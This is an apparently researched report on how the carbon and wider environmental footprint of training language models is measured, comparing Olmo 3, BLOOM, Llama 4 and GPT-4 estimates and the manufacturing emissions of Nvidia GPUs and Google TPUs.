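Frequent readings matter because a GPU's power draw changes abruptly during training. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier study of the institute's models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, that H100s drew more than 600 watts while training but only about 100 watts whenever the program paused to save a copy of the model. They measured one server in each run and extrapolated to the others.

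The factor of 1.74 comes from Epoch AI's estimates of typical data centres, not from measurements of this cluster. For the 32-billion-parameter run, it implies that each GPU and its share of the other equipment drew 1.13 kilowatts. This is even more than Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, so the result may be too high.

A fixed multiplier is also inaccurate when GPUs are waiting. During one stage of Olmo 3's training, some GPUs averaged about 212 watts, a third of their normal power. The formula then cuts the estimate for fans, memory and network equipment to a third as well, although much of that equipment keeps running. Such stages therefore probably used more electricity than the table shows.

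The figure for data generation is the weakest. Olmo 3 was trained partly on text generated by other models, which the institute ran on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD processors. Morrison and colleagues assumed that each processor drew 200 watts. Getting their 675 tonnes from that assumption requires the multiplier, PUE and grid intensity of the Texas cluster. Frontier is in Tennessee and has a different design, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

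### Why development took 82% of the GPU-hours

Leaving data generation aside, development took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. Development includes everything the developers ran before settling on the final recipe, including runs that failed. They tried different settings, compared mixtures of training text, and trained models without a particular ingredient to see what it contributed.

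| Stage | GPU-hours (thousands) | Share spent on development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 300 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferred answers | 67 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335 | 82.2% |

Mid-training is a short continuation of pretraining on carefully chosen text. Finding the right text took 2.4 million GPU-hours, compared with 62,000 for the final mid-training runs and the runs that taught the models to handle longer documents.

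Morrison and colleagues attribute development's high share to the number of stages. A model that only goes through pretraining needs one round of experiments, while Olmo 3 needed at least six. The breakdown only partly supports this explanation. Post-training, which covers the last three stages in the table, is growing, but without it development's share would still be 79%, because the experiments for pretraining and mid-training make up three quarters of all development.

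Development took a smaller share of compute in the institute's earlier models. The 2025 study covered models with up to 13 billion parameters and included 813 experimental runs, which emitted 159 tonnes. The final runs emitted 312 tonnes and hardware manufacture 22. Development emissions were half those of the final runs, or a third of the two combined. The Olmo 3 paper gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, but measured in GPU-hours it was 41%, so the share doubled with Olmo 3.

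The total also grew less than the published figures suggest. Morrison and colleagues compare 4,251 tonnes with 493 tonnes for the earlier models and call the increase roughly eightfold. But the 2025 study counted only the GPUs' own power and the PUE. Applying the factor of 1.74 to that study too raises the earlier total to about 840 tonnes and makes the increase fivefold.

It is less clear that development's share is rising across the field. In 2022, work other than BLOOM's final run already accounted for 63% of BigScience's active-power emissions, well above the share for the institute's models three years later. Bashir and colleagues cite a 96% share for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch. They suggest that the share depends on how unfamiliar the design is, since a team that reuses a known recipe needs fewer trials. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate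 that final runs account for only 10–23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies. This estimate is consistent with the Olmo 3 figure but supports it only loosely, because it comes from financial disclosures and measures money instead of GPU-hours.

Some waste also occurs during the final run. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 A100s. Twice, the model's error rose sharply and stayed high for so long that the team had to return to an earlier saved copy and train again from there. An outside estimate based on the number of tokens used to train the finished model would leave out this repeated training.

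Moving just Olmo 3's final runs to cleaner or borrowed machines would have affected only 15% of the project's emissions, because development produced the rest.

### The reasoning model and the factor of 17

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times the 5,659 used for Instruct. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which one group of GPUs, the generator, generates attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and another, the trainer, adjusts the parameters.

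Think writes out its reasoning, so its attempts average more than 10,000 tokens and can reach 32,768. Think also trained for more steps, and its trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens in total, compared with 564 million for Instruct. Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time, so the trainer's GPUs were idle about three quarters of the time. The generator used 87% of the electricity in Think's post-training.

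Morrison and colleagues estimated the generator's power instead of measuring it, and their estimate works out at 600 watts per GPU in every run they list. This assumption hardly affects the ratio, because Instruct's post-training also has a generator. At 400 watts per GPU, the ratio would be about 16.

The ratio depends much more on which training stages it includes. Morrison and colleagues left out the fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning that both variants went through first. Counting this shared stage in full for each variant lowers the ratio from 17 to 4. If pretraining is counted as well, Think used only 6% more electricity than Instruct. The difference is also much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter models, where post-training Think took 1.8 times as much energy as post-training Instruct. The factor of 17 is therefore accurate for one stage of one model, but it doesn't show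 that reasoning models in general take 17 times as much energy to train.

Including the experiments, however, reinforcement learning used 1.4 million GPU-hours, about as many as all the final runs together. The 6% would also grow quickly if developers extended this stage. Reflection AI did so with Beam, where reinforcement learning took more than twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

### What Meta, Google and Mistral disclose

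Most developers that publish anything report only the final run. Meta does so in its model cards, the short documents that accompany its Llama models. NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces the card for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025:

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Power per GPU (W) | Location-based (t CO2e) | Market-based (t CO2e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 | 700 | 1,354 | 0 |
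| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 | 700 | 645 | 0 |
| Total | 7.38 | | 1,999 | 0 |

Olmo 3's total of 4,251 tonnes is higher than Llama 4's because it includes more, so the totals alone don't show which model had the larger footprint. Llama 4's final runs used five times as many GPU-hours as Olmo 3's, on the same type of GPU.

Meta's method slightly overstates the GPUs' power and makes a larger error by leaving out the rest of the server. It uses the H100's rated maximum of 700 watts, while Morrison and colleagues measured about 650 in their largest run. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024) applies the same method to the previous generation, Llama 3.1, and arrives at about 30 gigawatt-hours for 39.3 million GPU-hours, excluding the ordinary processors and memory. With Olmo 3's measured power and its factor of 1.74, Llama 4's location-based figure would rise from 1,999 tonnes to about 3,200. If Meta's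 experiments also bore the same proportion to its final runs as the Allen Institute's did, which nobody outside Meta knows, the total would be around 18,000 tonnes.

Meta reports market-based emissions of zero because, according to its statement quoted in ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*, it has matched all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020. By that reasoning, every model Meta trains has market-based emissions of zero, regardless of how the training ran or how much electricity it used. A comparison between models therefore has to use the location-based column.

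Even that column is hard to compare across generations. According to Morrison and colleagues' 2025 study, Meta used the US average grid intensity for the first Llama models, did not specify an intensity for Llama 2, and used regional values for Llama 3. Google has disclosed less for Gemma, its family of open models. It gave a single figure of 131 tonnes for pretraining two models, without separating them or stating the electricity use and grid intensity used to calculate it.

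The French company Mistral published a life-cycle report on its model Mistral Large 2, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. The software developer Willison, in a post with the same title, thought the method sounded robust and that Mistral had given more detail than any other large AI laboratory. According to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, the analysis covers all the computing and manufacturing involved.

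The headline figure is nevertheless of little use for comparing training runs, because it combines training with 18 months of use. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* gives it as 20,400 tonnes of CO2e by January 2025. Emissions from use depend heavily on how popular a model is. When Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as a lightly used online service, it emitted about 19 kg a day, which would come to about 10 tonnes over 18 months, but a commercial chatbot has far more users. The 18-month period is also puzzling, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before the count ended. Mistral may have included earlier development or earlier models.

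Regulation may produce more consistent records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, as The Decoder also reports. They must give this documentation to the regulator on request but need not publish it.

### Four choices about the boundary

Bashir and colleagues, who work at Amazon, argued in July 2026 that differences like these come from developers' choices about which activities to count, which power to include, which stages of the hardware's life to cover, and which grid factor to use to convert electricity into emissions. The table applies the same choices to BLOOM and Olmo 3 to show how much each changes the result. Each row adds to the one above it, except the last, which replaces the local grid with the US average of 385 grams that *LLaMA* used for every model. Several of the figures were calculated from the published components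 and do not appear in the papers.

| What the total includes | BLOOM (t CO2e) | Olmo 3 (t CO2e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final runs, GPU power only | 25 | 310 |
| Other power that the developers counted | 39 | 647 |
| Hardware manufacture for the final runs | 50 | 666 |
| Experiments, data generation and their hardware | 141 | 4,251 |
| US average grid instead of the local one | 749 | 4,902 |

The same model can thus have a footprint of 25 or 749 tonnes for the same computing work. For BLOOM, the grid factor makes the largest difference because French electricity is much cleaner than the US average. Olmo 3 trained on a grid close to that average, so the choice of which activities to count matters most, and counting more of them raises the total more than sixfold.

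The grid, rather than efficiency, also explains some differences in emissions between models. Training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours by its developers' count, while training OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, used 324. Yet Luccioni and colleagues put emissions at 25 tonnes for BLOOM and 70 for OPT, because OPT was trained on a more carbon-intensive grid, which emitted 231 grams per kilowatt-hour. Bashir and colleagues recommend publishing electricity use and emissions separately, so that readers can tell whether low emissions come from efficient training or a clean grid.

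Many industries that make physical products have agreed on category rules that fix which stages a declaration must cover, but no such rules exist for AI models. ISO 14044, the general standard for life-cycle assessment, lets analysts omit only minor contributions, typically those below 1% of energy or mass. Experiments are far above that threshold in every project that has reported them, so a model footprint that counts only the final training run would not meet the standard.

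Bashir and colleagues do not expect developers to report everything at once. They propose three tiers, according to what stands in the way:

| Tier | What a developer reports | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Final run, with full system power, public estimates for hardware and the yearly average of the local grid | Willingness to publish |
| 2 | Experiments and data processing, manufacturers' own hardware data, hourly grid intensity | Collecting the data |
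| 3 | Shares of base models and shared clusters, average or marginal emission factors | Agreement on a method |

Llama 4's model card falls short of the first tier because it omits hardware manufacture and most of the server. Morrison and colleagues reached part of the second tier with Olmo 3. Their experiment logs would be hard for an outsider to reconstruct, but a developer can add up GPU-hours from records it usually keeps. Publishing just the ratio of a project's total GPU-hours to those of the final run would remove the largest uncertainty in most outside estimates.

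Companies keep adjusting a model after its release, so it is also unclear when training ends. An analyst can treat each update as a new model or add its emissions to those of the original. Treating updates as separate models makes the accounting easier, but the reported footprint then jumps with every update. Adding the emissions together avoids these jumps but requires recalculating the model's footprint each time.

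### Who counts the base model

Few organisations train a large model from scratch, but many fine-tune an existing one, called the base model. Suppose that 1,000 companies fine-tune Llama 4 and each emits one tonne. Total emissions are then 2,999 tonnes, of which 1,999 come from Meta's training and 1,000 from the fine-tuning. If every company also counts Meta's training in its own footprint, the companies together report about two million tonnes. If neither Meta nor the companies count it, 1,999 tonnes go unreported.

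ISO 14044 has procedures for dividing the emissions of a common input, but Bashir and colleagues find that none works well here. Dividing them by physical use would require knowing how much each company uses the model, which nobody can observe once the weights are public, and dividing them by revenue would require figures that companies keep confidential. The remaining option is to widen the boundary to include all the products, but this gives no sensible result for thousands of unrelated applications.

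They list three possible conventions, none of which the industry has adopted. The original developer could report all the training emissions, while users report only the emissions from their own fine-tuning and use. The developer could instead publish an amount for each download or request, which users would add to their own totals. Or each user could report a fraction of the training emissions and explain how it chose that fraction.

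Dividing the training emissions among downloads requires a forecast of how many there will be. If Meta expected a million downloads, it would assign 2 kg to each. If there were actually four million, users would report 8,000 tonnes in total, four times what the training emitted. Assigning all the emissions to the original developer requires no forecast and gives the right total, provided the developer reports them. Meta's model card suggests this convention where it states that the training emissions "will not be incurred by others".

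Raza and colleagues are more concerned about the emissions of fine-tuned models, which hardly anyone records. They argue that these could collectively exceed the emissions of the base model, but the available numbers don't support this so far. They cite 146 documented derivatives of one model family and put a full fine-tuning at up to 500 GPU-hours. Even at that maximum, the derivatives would take 73,000 GPU-hours in total, about 1% of the 7.7 million for training Llama 3. Undocumented derivatives could change this conclusion, but Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models contributed only about 4,000 of the 60,000 tonnes of emissions in their survey.

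Their proposal would still help with double counting. They want every model card to name the base model and list the hardware, GPU-hours and grid intensity of the additional training, so that anyone adding up footprints could count each base model once. But the footprint a company reports would vary widely with the convention it uses. A product built on Llama 4 might have a reported footprint of one tonne or 2,000 tonnes.

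## Nvidia's A100 and H100: why manufacturing is left out and what it adds

Most developers who report a training footprint count emissions from electricity but not from making the hardware. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first OLMo language model, describes this as standard practice and lists the manufacture, transport and disposal of hardware among the sources it omits. Manufacturing figures are easiest to trace for two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 from 2020 and its successor, the H100. BLOOM was trained on A100s, and Olmo 3 and Llama 4 were trained on H100s.

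How much manufacturing adds to the footprint depends mostly on the grid's carbon intensity. Generating the electricity for Olmo 3 in Texas emitted about 0.45 kg of CO2e per GPU-hour, and Morrison and colleagues added 0.013 kg for manufacturing, or 3%. One of the models in the first OLMo paper trained on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and generating its electricity emitted only an estimated 3.5 tonnes. If each GPU used about half a kilowatt, the run took roughly 295,000 GPU-hours. At 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, manufacturing would add 3.8 tonnes and more than double the footprint. LUMI's chips came from AMD, however, so their true manufacturing figure may differ.

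### How making a chip causes emissions

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers by depositing a film of material, projecting a pattern onto it with light and etching away the unwanted parts. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of such steps. The wafer is then cut into rectangular pieces called dies, about 63 for an H100.

Electricity usually causes the largest part of a fab's emissions, because the machines and air filters run day and night. Nvidia owns no fabs; according to its sustainability report for the year to January 2026, TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and most of this work takes place in Asia. The emissions from making a GPU therefore depend on the carbon intensity of grids such as Taiwan's, wherever the GPU is later used.

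Fabs also use fluorinated gases to etch patterns and clean machines. Some of these gases warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of CO2, so even the small amount that escapes treatment matters. Producing the silicon, chemicals and metals that fabs use causes further emissions.

One defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The yield is the share of dies that work, and the footprint of each working die includes part of the emissions from making the discarded ones. This matters for GPUs because their processor dies are close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print in one piece.

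Newer processes, which make smaller transistors, emit more per square centimetre because they need more steps and more energy. *Carbon Scaling* (Jiang and Chen, 2025) uses 1.2 kg of CO2e per square centimetre for the 12-nanometre process of Nvidia's V100, 1.6 kg for the A100's 7-nanometre process and 1.9 kg for the H100's 5-nanometre process. Hu (2025), who compiled a decade of data on processors, also finds that advanced processes have greatly increased manufacturing emissions.

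Memory adds more to the manufacturing footprint than the processor does. A GPU needs very fast memory right beside the processor, so manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked and connected vertically. An H100's memory stacks contain several times as much silicon as its processor, and all of that silicon has to go through a fab too.

### Working out the emissions of one die

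ACT, a model that researchers often use to estimate hardware emissions, combines these sources in one formula:

> emissions of one die = area × (fab grid intensity × electricity per area + gases per area + materials per area) ÷ yield

The A100's processor die measures 8.26 square centimetres. Suppose the fab uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre on a grid that emits 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour, gases add 0.20 kg and materials 0.45 kg per square centimetre, and 87.5% of the dies work:

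> 8.26 × (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.20 + 0.45) ÷ 0.875 = 13.2 kg

These inputs are invented, but together they give 1.6 kg per square centimetre, the same as Jiang and Chen's value for this process. If the fab's electricity were half as carbon-intensive, the die would account for 9.7 kg. If only 70% of the dies worked, it would account for 16.5 kg.

Even the higher figure is small compared with the emissions from training. Olmo 3's electricity emitted 13.2 kg for about every 29 GPU-hours, so the electricity for an H100 training on the Texas grid would take little more than a day to emit more than making such a die.

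Jiang and Chen estimate memory emissions from capacity instead of area, using 1.8 kg per gigabyte for the type of memory in the A100 and 1.9 kg for the type in the H100. This gives 72 kg for the memory in a 40-gigabyte A100, more than five times as much as for its processor. For an 80-gigabyte H100, the memory accounts for 152 kg and the processor for 15 kg. Adding up die areas while ignoring memory would therefore miss most of the footprint.

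### Why training reports leave manufacturing out

For years, developers had no manufacturing data to use. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that most had relied on substitutes. A 2022 study of Meta's AI infrastructure, for example, used the footprint of an Apple computer with a 28-core processor and two AMD graphics cards. A 2025 study scaled up figures for a Dell server. Nvidia itself had to collect the data from its suppliers. It estimated the emissions of everything it bought solely from what it had spent until its 2026 report, which was the first to use suppliers' data for key components.

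Many developers also rent their GPUs. They see an hourly price and perhaps an estimate of electricity use, but the cloud company has the details of the server's hardware. This is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* covers data-centre buildings and hardware, adding up the hardware's footprint from components to whole server racks. To find the footprint of one model, a customer still has to divide the total among all the jobs they ran.

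Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, emissions from making hardware count towards the buyer's scope 3, which includes supply-chain emissions. The same tonne appears in the fab's own emissions, Nvidia's scope 3 and the GPU buyer's scope 3, so each company can regard it as somebody else's. Scope 3 makes up more than 99% of Nvidia's footprint. It rose from 3.6 million tonnes in the company's 2024 financial year to 10.7 million in 2026, according to Greenpeace's *NVIDIA's FY2026 Sustainability Report Reveals Scope 3 Emissions Have Nearly Tripled*. Trellis' *NVIDIA top ESG priority slash power gobbled by AI chips* reports that purchased goods and services made up about 6 of 6.9 million tonnes in the 2025 financial year. A developer can't convert these totals into a figure per GPU, because Nvidia also sells gaming cards, network equipment and complete racks.

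Even someone with a figure per GPU must guess how long the GPU will last and how much of that time it will be in use. The same 150 kg per card comes to 3.4 grams per hour of use if the card lasts six years and is busy 85% of the time, as Luccioni and colleagues assumed for BLOOM, and 5.7 grams if it runs continuously for three years, as Falk and colleagues assumed.

The manufacturing emissions assigned to a job also depend on the formula used. Cloud Carbon Footprint's *Embodied Emissions* describes how this open-source tool multiplies a machine's manufacturing emissions by the fraction of its expected lifespan that a job reserves and by the share of the machine reserved. Emissions for the hours when the machine is idle are therefore not assigned to any job. Falk and colleagues instead divide by the hours of actual use, so the jobs' footprints together include all of the machine's manufacturing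 emissions.

Software that measures footprints usually reads a computer's power sensors, which don't capture emissions from manufacturing the chips. This may be changing too. CodeCarbon, a tool that estimates emissions while a program runs, now keeps a dataset of manufacturing emissions with about 288 entries for servers and components, a tenth of the number it has for GPU power ratings.

Regulation gives developers little reason to account for manufacturing. The energy records that the EU's AI Act requires do not cover it. Falk and colleagues argue that such rules have drawn attention to the efficiency of data centres and away from manufacturing. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *From Cradle to Cloud*, reviewed the literature across eight stages of an AI system's life and found that manufacturing still receives limited attention and that most reports rely on CO2e estimates from coarse proxies.

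A developer who always leaves out manufacturing omits one of the largest sources of emissions when training on a clean grid. Where manufacturing is only 3% of the total, the omission would hardly matter next to the other errors in most estimates.

### Is manufacturing a sunk cost?

One can also argue for leaving manufacturing out on purpose, because the factory emissions of a GPU already installed are the same whether it trains a model or stands idle. Economists call this a sunk cost, which should not affect decisions about what to do next.

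Leaving out manufacturing emissions is right for scheduling. Suppose a laboratory has two idle clusters on a grid that emits 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, and each GPU draws 1 kilowatt in either. The newer cluster has a PUE of 1.2, so its electricity emits 36 grams per GPU-hour, while the older one has a PUE of 1.5 and emits 45. The laboratory assigns 25 grams per hour for manufacturing to the newer GPUs and 12.5 to the older ones, because it plans to keep the older ones for longer. With manufacturing included, the older cluster looks better, at 57.5 grams compared with 61. But running the job there would emit 9 grams more per GPU-hour, because the manufacturing emissions have already occurred for both clusters.

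The argument that manufacturing emissions are sunk fails for reporting, because a footprint is meant to show a model's share of the emissions that the whole activity caused. If manufacturing emissions are treated as sunk for every job, no model's footprint includes them. Companies buy GPUs because they expect to have jobs for them, so the emissions from making the GPUs are partly due to those jobs.

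Manufacturing emissions aren't sunk when a developer orders new GPUs for its next model, because it makes that decision before the emissions occur. Training on an existing GPU could also lead to manufacturing emissions. Falk and colleagues point out that sustained heat degrades silicon and causes failures, so a long run could make the owner replace the GPU sooner. If the owner would have retired it on the same date anyway, the extra wear causes no manufacturing emissions.

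### From 150 to 463 kg per GPU

Some of the figures for the A100 and the H100 are reused numbers, not independent estimates. To calculate BLOOM's footprint, Luccioni and colleagues used a placeholder of 150 kg of CO2e for manufacturing each A100 and added the server separately.

For H100s, Morrison and colleagues adopted BLOOM's assumptions in their 2025 study, which they give as 3,700 kg for a server with eight GPUs, or 463 kg per GPU. Eight GPUs at 150 kg each account for 1,200 kg, which leaves 2,500 kg for the rest of the server, or 313 kg per GPU. This split matches BLOOM's results, because spreading 2,500 kg per server over six years at 85% use gives the 7.6 tonnes that Luccioni and colleagues assigned to servers. Over four years, 463 kg per GPU rounds to 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, the value that Morrison and colleagues used again for Olmo 3.

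Nvidia's 2025 *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives a footprint of 1,312 kg for a baseboard with eight H100 GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU. The consultancy WSP carried out the study, and reviewers checked it against the ISO standard for product footprints. Suppliers provided data on materials and energy for parts that make up more than 92% of the board's weight. WSP filled the gaps from databases and took its estimates for the chip fabs from a public tool by the research centre imec.

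The 1,312 kg figure covers the baseboard from mining to final assembly, including the memory, the heatsinks and the chips that connect the GPUs. It excludes the rest of the server, such as its ordinary processors and power supplies, as well as delivery, use and disposal. Nvidia's 164 kg therefore replaces the 150 kg placeholder and is not comparable with the 463 kg.

| Figure | kg CO2e per GPU | What it covers |
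| --- | --- | --- |
| Luccioni and colleagues, A100 | 150 | GPU card, placeholder |
| Morrison and colleagues, H100 | 463 | The same 150 kg plus an eighth of a server |
| NVIDIA, H100 | 164 | GPU plus an eighth of the baseboard |
| NVIDIA's figure plus BLOOM's server | 477 | GPU, baseboard and an eighth of a server |

With the new data, manufacturing emissions for Olmo 3 would rise only from 172 tonnes to about 177, as the last row shows. The figures are close partly by luck, because the placeholder stood for an A100 and Nvidia's figure is for a newer chip with a different amount of memory. Two thirds of the 477 kg still come from the server, for which Luccioni and colleagues used an ordinary HPE model, so better GPU data alone can't establish the manufacturing emissions of an AI server.

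Jiang and Chen's estimates for the H100's processor and memory total 167 kg. This is even closer to Nvidia's figure, but only by coincidence, because the estimates cover only the silicon. In Nvidia's breakdown, chips account for 110 kg per GPU, of which 68 kg is memory. Jiang and Chen's estimate for memory is more than twice that.

Morrison and colleagues' 2026 paper on Olmo 3 says that GPU manufacturers do not disclose the environmental impact of their products, although Nvidia had already published a figure for the GPU they used. Their complaint is partly justified, because Nvidia's summary is a few pages long and gives neither the yield nor the electricity its fabs used. Falk and colleagues object that outsiders can't reproduce the result.

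### Newer chips

Nvidia has since published a second footprint, for the H100's successor, the B200. It reports 2,274 kg for a baseboard with eight GPUs, or 284 kg per GPU, which is 73% more than for the H100. Memory accounts for nearly half of the B200's footprint. Each B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the memory's emissions doubled even though emissions per gigabyte fell slightly. TechInsights' *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025) calls the memory stack the new emissions hotspot and forecasts that making GPUs for AI will cause 8.7% of the semiconductor industry's emissions by 2030.

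Nvidia prefers to compare the two chips by the work they can do. In a post on its developer site, NVIDIA reports that manufacturing emissions fell by 24%, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per 10^18 operations. The post doesn't spell out the lifetime behind these figures, but both match four years of uninterrupted work at the top speeds in the datasheets:

> H100: 1,312 kg ÷ (16 × 10^15 operations per second × 4 years) ≈ 0.65 g per 10^18 operations
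>
> B200: 2,274 kg ÷ (36 × 10^15 operations per second × 4 years) ≈ 0.50 g per 10^18 operations

Those speeds assume that the chip skips multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity that ordinary training usually can't use. Without sparsity, the peak speed is half as high. A GPU that reaches 35% of this lower peak would have manufacturing emissions of almost 4 grams per 10^18 operations.

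The 24% saving holds only if both chips achieve the same share of their peak speed. If a developer reaches 40% on H100s and 30% on B200s, the saving disappears. This could happen because a faster processor is idle more of the time if memory and networks do not keep up.

The new figures can also be used to estimate when replacing hardware reduces emissions. Manufacturing a B200 and an eighth of BLOOM's server emits about 600 kg of CO2e. With a PUE of 1.2 and a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the new GPU has to save 1,250 kilowatt-hours to offset these emissions, about what an H100 and its share of the server use in seven weeks. On a 30-gram grid, it has to save more than 16,000 kilowatt-hours, which the H100 and its share of the server would use in nearly two years.

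### Taking an A100 apart

To find out what is in a GPU, Falk and colleagues dismantled broken A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory that cloud companies had given them. They divided the card into its casing, heatsink, circuit board, power-supply modules, and processor with memory. They dissolved the components' packaging in hot sulphuric acid, then measured the exposed dies with a caliper.

To find out which elements the parts contained, the researchers ground up the parts, heated them to 500°C to destroy the plastics and dissolved the remains in acids. They then analysed the solutions in a hot plasma, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. Because this method destroys plastic, they used standard data for the casing. They also added an allowance for material that manufacturers lose during production.

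Falk and colleagues used these data to estimate 16 environmental impacts, including climate change, water use and toxicity. They assumed that a GPU lasts three years, is always in use and draws its rated 400 watts. They counted only the card, not the server, network or cooling.

Falk and colleagues estimate the card's footprint at 128 kg of CO2e up to the factory gate, or 141 kg with air freight and disposal. They take this as confirmation of the 150 kg used for BLOOM, but the confirmation is weaker than it seems because most of the carbon comes from energy use and gases in the fab. These can't be measured from the finished card, so they relied on a commercial database. Their own laboratory data changed the card's estimated footprint by less than 2%, while using imec's database for the processor and memory changed the estimate for those components by around 50%.

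Nvidia's breakdown also differs from theirs in places. The table gives kilograms of CO2e per GPU, calculated from the published shares.

| Part | A100 (Falk and colleagues) | H100 (NVIDIA) | B200 (NVIDIA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor, memory and other chips | 113 | 110 | 221 |
| Cooling parts | 5 | 29 | 33 |
| Everything else, including assembly | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 128 | 164 | 284 |

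An A100 with half the memory should have lower chip emissions than an H100, so the difference in the first row probably comes more from the databases than from the hardware. Nvidia used imec's data for its fabs, which would explain the result if imec's figures are lower than the other database's. The figures for the cooling parts differ by a factor of six. Nvidia's baseboard includes more of these parts, and its suppliers also reported the energy they used to make them, which can't be determined by analysing the metal.

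For BLOOM, the assumed lifetime of the GPUs matters more than any of this. Falk and colleagues attribute 5.8 tonnes of manufacturing emissions to the model's GPUs, compared with 3.6 tonnes in Luccioni and colleagues' estimate. Falk and colleagues use a lower figure per card, but they spread it over three years instead of six.

### GPT-4 and the copper heatsink

Falk and colleagues then applied their results to GPT-4, using an unofficial figure of 57 million GPU-hours and assuming that training took place in Iowa. They estimated a climate impact of roughly 9,600 tonnes. Electricity use causes 96% of this, while making, shipping and disposing of the GPUs account for about 300 tonnes.

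Morand and colleagues attribute a very different share of GPT-4's carbon footprint to hardware, 20% or about 3,000 tonnes. They included the servers, which explains some of the gap, but adding 313 kg of server emissions for each GPU would raise Falk and colleagues' figure only to around 1,000 tonnes. The rest of the gap must come from different assumptions about the hardware, its lifetime or the hours of use. Even after allowing for the servers, estimates of manufacturing emissions for GPT-4, whose developer discloses nothing, differ by a factor of about three.

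Manufacturing contributes more than electricity use in six of the 16 impact categories and less in the other ten. It causes 94% of GPT-4's contribution to cancer-related human toxicity, 81% of its freshwater eutrophication (the excess of nutrients that makes algae grow) and 71% of its depletion of minerals and metals.

Most of the toxicity comes from the heatsink, the block of metal that carries heat away from the chip. It is 98% copper, and mining and refining copper release toxic substances. The heatsink causes 4% of the carbon from making an A100 but 91% of the cancer-related toxicity, and it accounts for about 86% of the cancer-related toxicity of training GPT-4. It is also the main cause of metal depletion and of eutrophication, since water draining from copper mines can pollute rivers and lakes. The processor and memory cause 82% of the manufacturing carbon but little of the toxicity,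 because they contain little metal.

An estimate based only on the chip misses this. For their first study, Morrison and colleagues used the weight of the silicon, about 2 grams per H100, to calculate the impact of mining rare metals and found it negligible, but an A100 card weighs 1.5 kg. They also used the area of the H100's processor to estimate that making one takes about 100 litres of water. That estimate leaves out the memory too.

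A share of 94% doesn't show how large the toxicity is. To compare different impacts, Falk and colleagues divided each by the amount one person could cause in a year if humanity stayed within estimated ecological limits. The table shows how many people's annual allowances GPT-4's training used up.

| Impact | People's annual allowance |
| --- | --- |
| Climate change | 11,522 |
| Fossil resources | 3,943 |
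| Particulate matter | 2,884 |
| Freshwater ecotoxicity | 1,421 |
| Human toxicity, cancer | 708 |
| Minerals and metals | 678 |

Climate change is still the largest impact by a wide margin, which gives some support to the usual focus on carbon, but this ranking depends on the grid. Training BLOOM with French electricity used up only 53 people's allowance for climate change, but about 100 people's for particulate matter and nearly 200 people's for fossil resources, a category that includes uranium under this method.

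The toxicity figures are much less certain than those for carbon, because the harm from a toxic substance depends on who lives nearby and how well the mine or factory contains it, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it is emitted. The method estimates additional cases of disease worldwide and can't show whether a few people face a large risk or many face a small one. The people at risk are mostly those living near mines, factories and waste sites, who often have little access to the models. Falk and colleagues had no data on illegal disposal of electronic waste, so they may have underestimated the toxicity.

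These impacts come from producing the metal, so moving a training run to a cleaner grid would hardly reduce them. Using each GPU for longer would reduce them more. In Falk and colleagues' calculations, shortening a GPU's life from three years to one triples the cancer-related toxicity assigned to a model, and extending it from three years to four cuts that toxicity by about a quarter.

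## Google's TPUs: a manufacturer's life-cycle assessment

Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so it has manufacturing details and power readings that outsiders lack. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to assess five of Google's TPUs from raw materials to disposal. It finds that electricity causes about 90% of a chip's emissions over six years, or roughly three quarters if Google takes credit for the clean power it buys.

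Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2020) had concluded the opposite in *Chasing Carbon*, finding that most emissions from data-centre operators, including Google, came from construction, infrastructure and hardware manufacturing. Most of the disagreement comes from accounting rules, which can also more than double or halve the footprint a developer reports for a training run.

### How Google counted a chip's emissions

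Schneider and colleagues assessed whole machines, each consisting of a host computer with ordinary processors and its attached TPUs. Each host has eight TPUs in the v4i, v5e and v6e machines, which are used both to train models and to run finished ones. Hosts in the v4 and v5p machines, which Google aims mainly at training large language models, have four.

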